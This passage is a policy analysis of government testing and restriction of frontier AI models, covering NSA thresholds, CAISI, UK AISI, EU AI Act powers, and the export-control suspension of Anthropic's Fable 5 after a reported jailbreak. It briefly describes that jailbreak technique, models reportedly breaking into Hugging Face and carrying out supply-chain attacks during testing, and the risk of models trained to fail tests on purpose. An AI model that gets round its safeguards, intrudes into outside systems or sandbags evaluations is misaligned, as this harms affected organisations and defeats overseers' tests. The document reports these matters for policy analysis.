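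But the NSA also has uses for a capable model beyond testing it. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service describes the memorandum as related to the executive order and notes that it gives the NSA's AI Security Center a part in protecting AI technology and data centres. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, is therefore also a likely user of them and an adviser on their security, so a developer might reasonably ask which role an NSA tester is acting in.

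### CAISI loses its directors and its voice

CAISI was still testing models in June 2026 when officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some in the administration resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

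The framework was finished in August, according to the White House, so the original reason for the halt should have expired then. That month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports still had not resumed in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. After five months, the halt looked less like a brief pause during a reorganisation and more like a policy, although the administration had not publicly explained it as one.

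The centre had trouble keeping a director over the same period. In April 2026 the White House asked its director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he took the post. Some officials believed the reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

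Control then moved towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

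The informal reporting that AP described on 8 November is a looser arrangement. AP relied on anonymous sources for this, as the Journal and The Information did for much of their accounts. However, the three reports come from different newsrooms over five months and agree on the direction, and the directors' departures are public.

Critics told AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The April resignation suggests that political pressure could also be used against a company the administration dislikes. Neither AP nor the Journal reported that anyone had changed a test result, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had.

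Some people told AP that the move, by bringing the centre closer to Trump, could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A testing body whose warnings reach the president quickly may do more good than an independent one whose reports nobody in power reads. Giving up independence for that influence would be worthwhile if the centre could also publish its findings, because readers could then check whether its new position had affected its conclusions.

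### UK AISI's access and the American request

Unlike CAISI, UK AISI has kept publishing reports, although those on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out weeks after the models did. A customer deciding on release day whether to use a new model has to rely on what the developer chose to put in the system card.

Publishing affects UK AISI's bargaining position because a developer that gives it early access risks an unflattering result becoming public, as the supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra did. A tester that doesn't publish its findings is safer for the company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with UK AISI anyway, perhaps because its approval is worth more when it also publishes criticism.

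In September 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to let American agencies test new models first and not to share them with UK AISI before release. By October it had reportedly dropped the request. UK AISI's early access continued or resumed for at least one model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The US government could reasonably argue that it should test models before other governments do. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find some in American government networks, and the government would want to fix those before anyone else, including allies, sees them. Each additional tester also adds another place from which the model could leak.

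Besides giving American agencies priority, the request could make UK AISI wait for the public release. UK AISI would then lose access to the version without safeguards, and the developer could not use its findings to fix problems before release. CAISI had published nothing for about three months, so if UK AISI were also shut out, neither government would be publishing results based on early access.

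UK AISI's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers' goodwill, because the most important developers are American companies that have to stay on good terms with Washington. A British law compelling access would not fully solve this, because the two governments could make contradictory demands of an American company.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI's arrangements |
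|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber and biological, plus unauthorised conduct |
| Access before release | Yes, with no published minimum period | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Yes, for varying periods |
| Known participants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Undisclosed in late August | OpenAI and Anthropic among others |
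| Publication of results | Halted in June 2026 | Classified process | Continuing in December 2026 |

### Do developers want to be tested?

The case for voluntary access starts from the premise that developers want it. The best evidence that they do comes from June 2026, when OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities while officials were restricting it. Companies do not usually lobby to strengthen a body that examines their products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also praised CAISI's ability to run sophisticated tests.

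OpenAI may have supported CAISI because it preferred a civilian tester to review by security officials. The Journal's article reports analysts' concern that such officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. That prospect would give OpenAI good reason to defend CAISI, which it has worked with since 2024. Its support shows that it wanted this tester on these terms, but does not show how it would treat a stricter one.

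The next premise is that voluntary agreements can be made and changed faster than laws. CAISI added three developers and rewrote two agreements without waiting for Congress, and the agencies produced the August framework in 60 days. Cyber tests go out of date within months, so a law that prescribed a particular test in 2024 would have been useless by 2026.

One argument against informal arrangements is that officials can undo them as quickly as they made them. CAISI stopped publishing because it was told to. A law could require developers to give access but let the agency choose the tests.

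Supporters also argue that companies share more when sharing is voluntary, because a developer that can end the arrangement has less to fear from revealing how its safeguards work. But compulsory disclosure can also be confidential. Drug companies, for example, have to give regulators their trade secrets, and the law protects those secrets afterwards. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal computers would become a more attractive target for spies and thieves if they held sensitive details of many models. This risk applies whether sharing is voluntary or compulsory.

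A law could make OpenAI deliver a model on a certain date, but it could hardly make the company's engineers work as closely with UK AISI as they did in 2025. The best results of voluntary testing came from that sort of help, which is a good argument for keeping the cooperation. A law that set a minimum level of access would not have to end it.

### What happens when interests diverge

Opponents argue that voluntary access is least reliable when it is most needed. Let *v* be the value to a developer of taking part in government tests, *p* the chance that the tests delay the release, and *D* the cost of a delay. A developer that cares only about money takes part if

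*v* > *p* × *D*.

Suppose that joining a voluntary scheme is worth $50 million to a developer and a delayed release would cost it $1 billion. If the chance of a delay is 2%, the expected cost is $20 million and the developer joins. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $100 million and the developer declines. The chance of a delay is presumably highest for the most dangerous models, so a voluntary scheme would lose access to those models.

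This argument holds *v* fixed, but a dangerous model also gives its developer more to gain from testing, because a serious attack carried out with it could bring lawsuits and new laws. Refusing would also look bad. The government has other ways to press a company too, as it showed in June when it used export controls. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' willingness to comply. The episode might persuade developers that cooperating is safer than refusing, or that showing officials a powerful model invites restrictions.

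The events of 2026 only partly fit the opponents' prediction. OpenAI kept giving UK AISI early access as its models became much better at hacking. The visible failures were on the government side. CAISI stopped publishing and lost two directors, and its superiors tried to delay its British partner's tests. This evidence is incomplete, though, because the August framework's membership was not disclosed, so a developer could have refused to take part without the public finding out.

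Bills in Congress would make some testing before release compulsory. Compulsory testing would deal with developers that refuse, but it would not by itself have prevented any of the government's failures. To keep CAISI publishing, a law would have had to require publication and protect the director from dismissal.

### Who should set a secret threshold

The remaining dispute is over the NSA director's power to set the threshold and, in effect, to decide which models reach it. Critics argue that people who apply a standard should not be able to change it to suit a particular case. The NSA could lower the threshold to get early access to a certain model, or the White House could ask for a higher one to spare a favoured company trouble. With the threshold classified, outsiders could not tell that it had changed.

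Many agencies both set a standard and test against it. AP gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, analyses the results and writes the national safety rules. Few people find this sinister, because the agency publishes its crash data. If it lowered a standard to help one carmaker, the others would notice. Combining the roles is therefore a problem mainly when the standard is secret.

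Defenders of the secrecy can answer that cyber tests are unlike crash tests. A list of the tasks that worry the NSA would show attackers what the agency knows how to do and which weaknesses it fears. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, or train them to fail those tasks on purpose, and either would make the scores meaningless. These are strong reasons to keep the tasks secret but weaker reasons to hide the threshold, which officials could describe in general terms without revealing the tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish general descriptions of their own thresholds.

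The order's defenders can also point out that the director has to consult other officials and that a designation does not stop anyone from releasing a model. But consultation is a limited check, because those officials also work for the president. On intelligence matters, the NSA answers to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of coordinating AI policy in October. A committee of Congress with access to the classified tests would be a more independent check, and it could ask whether the threshold had changed and why without revealing any of the tasks.

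A designation is meant to lead to government access, with the government and the company choosing the first users together. It may also affect how an administration with other legal powers treats the company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that decisions like these "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He also argued that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, which no cyber benchmark would detect.

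Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from a developer's own disclosures. People outside the process cannot tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" cyber rating whether it is a covered frontier model, because they do not know how the NSA's threshold compares with OpenAI's. When a developer releases a model only to selected partners, they also cannot tell whether the company restricted it on its own judgement or because the government had designated it and helped to choose who would get it first.

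## Access and restriction by legal order

A government needs legal power to act without a developer's consent. It may have the power to demand information about a model, test it, or stop or limit its release, and it can have one of these powers without the others. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, although no federal law gave the government a general right to test them.

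| Who holds the power | Demand information | Test without consent | Stop or limit a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, under Article 91 of the AI Act | Yes, under Article 92 | Yes, under Article 93 |
| US federal government | No general power over AI developers | No general power | Export licences, on a disputed legal basis |
| UK AISI | No | No | No |

### The European Union's powers

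Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

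Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and other information that show whether a developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and can require access to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses information or access, or ignores such a measure, faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

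The Commission's powers before a release are less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this is a structural gap. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a lawyer could argue that the Act's duties did not cover them.

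Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, so this duty can apply during training. But the notification does not give the AI Office access to the model for testing, and nothing in Articles 91 to 93 requires a developer to wait for the AI Office before releasing a model.

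A developer that supplies a restricted model to a single European bank has arguably placed it on the EU market. But if only American organisations have the model, the AI Office would struggle to claim a right to test it, even though an attacker who obtained it could use it against European hospitals.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for more reporting than the Act specifies. Developers can sign the Code as a way to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have done so. Signatories agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and to supply a report on each systemic-risk model by the time it goes on the market. The report covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for thinking release is acceptable. It may reach the AI Office on release day, which leaves no time to check it before release.

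The framework also has to identify who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. An official who finds a problem should therefore know which manager is accountable for it.

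The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August, the day Virkkunen publicly confirmed them. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48, however, says the companies in this larger group were answering questions about safety and security, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their safeguards. Virkkunen did not name the recipients in her comments to the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

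A request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law. The questions about independent evaluations could help the AI Office decide which models it should test itself.

Some American states also require developers to disclose information. According to 虎嗅网, California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in retraining when determining which models it covers, and a new Illinois law applies to development as well as release. In both states, the main disclosure duties still take effect when the developer deploys the model.

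### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total in the weeks before the release trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

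A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that officials did not object. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the launch. Any such approval would have had no legal force, because the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier created no licence for new models.

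On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. to give it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

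The models remained available. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

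Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Checking people who logged in directly would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee could also reach a model through company software that sent requests to it automatically.

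The order made no exception for allies. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 weeks earlier, but it would have needed an American licence to keep using the models. Any EU body would have needed one too, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

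Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution, but none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

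The administration's supporters described a much worse problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon almost has to be serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

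The public evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic. The company named the models it had compared. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not wholly independent, but the government published no analysis contradicting her. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

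Still, Amazon's technique might have unlocked more than Amazon demonstrated. Fable 5 contained the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a person who got past the classifiers once might have gone on to reach more dangerous abilities. Weaker models could not have posed that further risk, however well they did on Amazon's examples. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. That explains why officials treated Fable 5 differently, but not why they needed to act within hours.

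Accounts of Anthropic's conduct also conflict. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company began by saying it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Both sources could be describing the same calls, since Anthropic declined to take the models down within 90 minutes but may have been willing to repair the safeguards. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

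In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no evidence for it. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

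Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department acted as though it could not trust safeguards that the government's own testing centre rated highly. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so it released no report that could settle the point. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes some of the concern to NSA reviewers, who may have reached a different view.

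By both sides' accounts, nobody had discovered a new ability in the model. The government had worked with Anthropic on testing before the launch, and both knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking. Within three days of the launch, officials lost confidence in the safeguards and in the company's response to a report about them. Testing before release could not prevent this, because a few groups of testers cannot try everything outsiders will think of later. A developer whose model has passed a government test therefore has no assurance that the model will stay on sale.

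### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online law journal. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

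The letter relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. To use either, the government has to show that it controls the item and that the company is exporting it.

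Both points are doubtful. A customer of Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

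The government could reply that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers amount to a partial copy, giving a foreign laboratory access looks more like an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive and compares model access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code for computers to run. An expert can sometimes slowly reconstruct something like the source from the object code, but the rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model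 an export.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answer might instead count as controlled technology if somebody needed it to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of remote access, because the user does receive the answer. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any answers or controlled items.

The order was also much broader than the danger it named. The military intelligence rule applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but says a worldwide licence requirement on that ground has no precedent.

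Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm and may leave the court with little to decide. If no court rules on whether the department had that authority, officials can claim it again.

The process had few internal checks either. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. His objection holds whether or not the order was justified, because developers can't comply with an unpublished standard.

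### The return and its conditions

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

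Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained blocked. This was reasonable if officials trusted the selected users of Mythos 5 more than they trusted the classifiers that restricted the public's use of the same model. It also fits the view that the dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards, since nobody needed to jailbreak Mythos 5 to use its cyber abilities.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his statement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had needed that approval in practice, although no statute required it.

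By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company accepted that the change would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the return about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the new classifier did little to hinder attackers and led to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

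Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It would promptly report serious jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response. It would provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and it would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited similar commitments as the basis for lifting the controls, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short, according to Baran. The commitments were formally voluntary, but Anthropic could lose its right to supply foreign users if it broke them.

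One proposal dealt directly with the disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

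By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the last two, because asking a model to read code and fix it takes little skill. With a shared scale, each side would have had to say which part of the danger it was worried about, though that alone would not have produced agreement in June.

The June order affected other developers too. On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved partners after receiving only a request. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the events had told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's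 supposedly voluntary process.

### The American AI Security Act

A bill in Congress would replace this implied threat with a legal duty. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

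The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This scope is wider than that of Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber ability. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

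The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee, where it remained on 17 November. By then, Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress might do. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan relies instead on independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In June the two members published a broader draft that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for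 it, ten times its present funding. CAISI would evaluate AI systems under the draft, but its standards would remain voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### Should review be compulsory?

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The clearance argument is strong for biological and radiological weapons, where a tester may need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer, but weaker for finding flaws in commercial software, which private companies test every day.

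Compulsory review could also make the government more predictable. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had reason to say so after 12 June, since a 60-day review with known rules is easier to plan for than a 90-minute telephone demand. But Anthropic says it had supported the principle before then, and such a law would bind it as well as its competitors.

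The American AI Security Act would meet only part of that standard. It sets a deadline and applies to every developer with a covered model. But the NSA is used to working in secret, and a developer told to change its model would need to know why in order to challenge the decision.

A review before release would probably not have prevented the events of June, because the government had already helped test Fable 5 and Amazon's report came after the launch. A developer could pass the NSA's review and still receive a letter from the Commerce Department three days later, unless a new law also limited the use of export controls. Congress could allow emergency restrictions after release but require written reasons, prompt court review and an early expiry date. The EU's law already allows action after release, though the Commission would be unlikely to complete the required steps in an afternoon,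 and developers can challenge fines in the EU's courts. A faster power is useful during an attack, but it is harder to justify if weaker models on public sale can do what the restricted model can.

A full 60-day review would cause a considerable delay, taking up most of the 75 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Developers would not necessarily release models less often, since they could train one while the NSA reviewed another. But each model would still reach customers up to two months late, including customers who wanted it to repair their software. The delay would be shorter if the NSA began its review during training.

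The NSA might not be able to keep up with the reviews. Suppose five developers each release four covered models or major updates a year, and every review takes 60 days. One team could complete about six reviews a year, so the NSA would need four teams for all 20. Two teams could complete 12, and the other eight models could go on sale without a completed review. The deadline protects developers from an agency that stalls, but it also means that a staff shortage would let some models skip full review, even though review is compulsory. Making developers wait indefinitely would be worse for them and would let an administration block a model by doing nothing.

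*Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government intervention could lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules and few models are approved. A large developer can afford staff to deal with the NSA, while a new competitor may run out of money while waiting. The danger is smaller if the law covers only the most capable models, because any company able to train one already has a lot of money. The danger grows if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models improve, since the law would then cover more companies every year.

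American review also offers limited protection against foreign models. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, could reproduce the exploit Amazon had obtained from Fable 5, so an order keeping Fable 5 off the market would not have kept that exploit from anyone who could use Kimi. This is a reason not to restrict a model for abilities that are already widespread. It is a much weaker reason when an American model can do something that no available rival can, which is the case compulsory review is meant for.

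## Capability thresholds for cyber risk

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent. It names an ability that would make the harm much more likely, picks tests to stand in for that ability, and adopts a rule for deciding from the results whether a model has it. The tests have to be stand-ins because letting a model try to shut down a real power grid, for example, could cause the harm.

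OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For cybersecurity, it defines two capability levels, High and Critical, based roughly on a model's ability to automate serious attacks. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, and a score above the mark suggests that a model may have reached a level. It can add slower studies by its own experts or outside evaluators. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

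Any of these parts can be faulty. A developer that worried only about power grids might overlook a model that was good at stealing from banks. A test may measure the wrong skill, and a vague rule may let a company reach whichever conclusion suits its release schedule.

### Rule-out and precaution

A rule-out is a test result low enough to show that a model is below a threshold. It usually comes from a task easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't exploit a flaw in lightly defended software even after being told about the flaw, it is very unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. Once the model passes the easier test, the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, but hasn't shown that the model has it either.

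OpenAI's easy cyber tests stopped being useful within about a year. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached it. By September, it had retired two of its tests for that threshold because models had become too capable for them.

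Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* points out that general improvements in reasoning and coding may raise cyber risk even when the developer hasn't optimised the model for cyberattacks.

Where no rule-out is possible, a developer may treat the threshold as reached. Let *q* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* the loss if a model over the threshold goes out without extra safeguards, and *C* the cost of those safeguards, including any delay. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when

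*q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the model is over the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that it is over the threshold is more than 1%, or more than 2% if they would prevent only half the loss. A developer that waits for proof before adding them is requiring a much higher probability than either.

But the developer pays most of *C*, while most of *L* falls on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would take precautions later than the public would want.

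Precaution also makes a rating harder to interpret. When a company says it is treating a model as High, it may have strong evidence that the model is dangerous, or it may no longer have tests hard enough to show that it isn't.

### The thresholds in force

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A hardened target is a system whose owner has fixed the usual weaknesses and added defences.

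A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. The second condition is that the model can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

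OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one for cyber uplift, which a model reaches when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating but set no formal threshold for it. The NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 remains classified.

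These differences could lead two companies to rate the same model differently even if they agreed on every test result. For example, a model might let a skilled attacker do a month's work in a day but get stuck whenever it works alone. It might well reach Google DeepMind's level, which is about helping attackers, but it would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is about what the model can do by itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the harm it aims to prevent more broadly than that threshold does, and includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

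*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cyber. It also objected that the framework did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Terms such as "many" and "reasonably hardened" leave a lot to the Safety Advisory Group's judgment. OpenAI can publish a pass mark for each new test without rewriting the definition. This would address the possible objection that a precise score in the definition would soon be out of date, as OpenAI's retired tests show.

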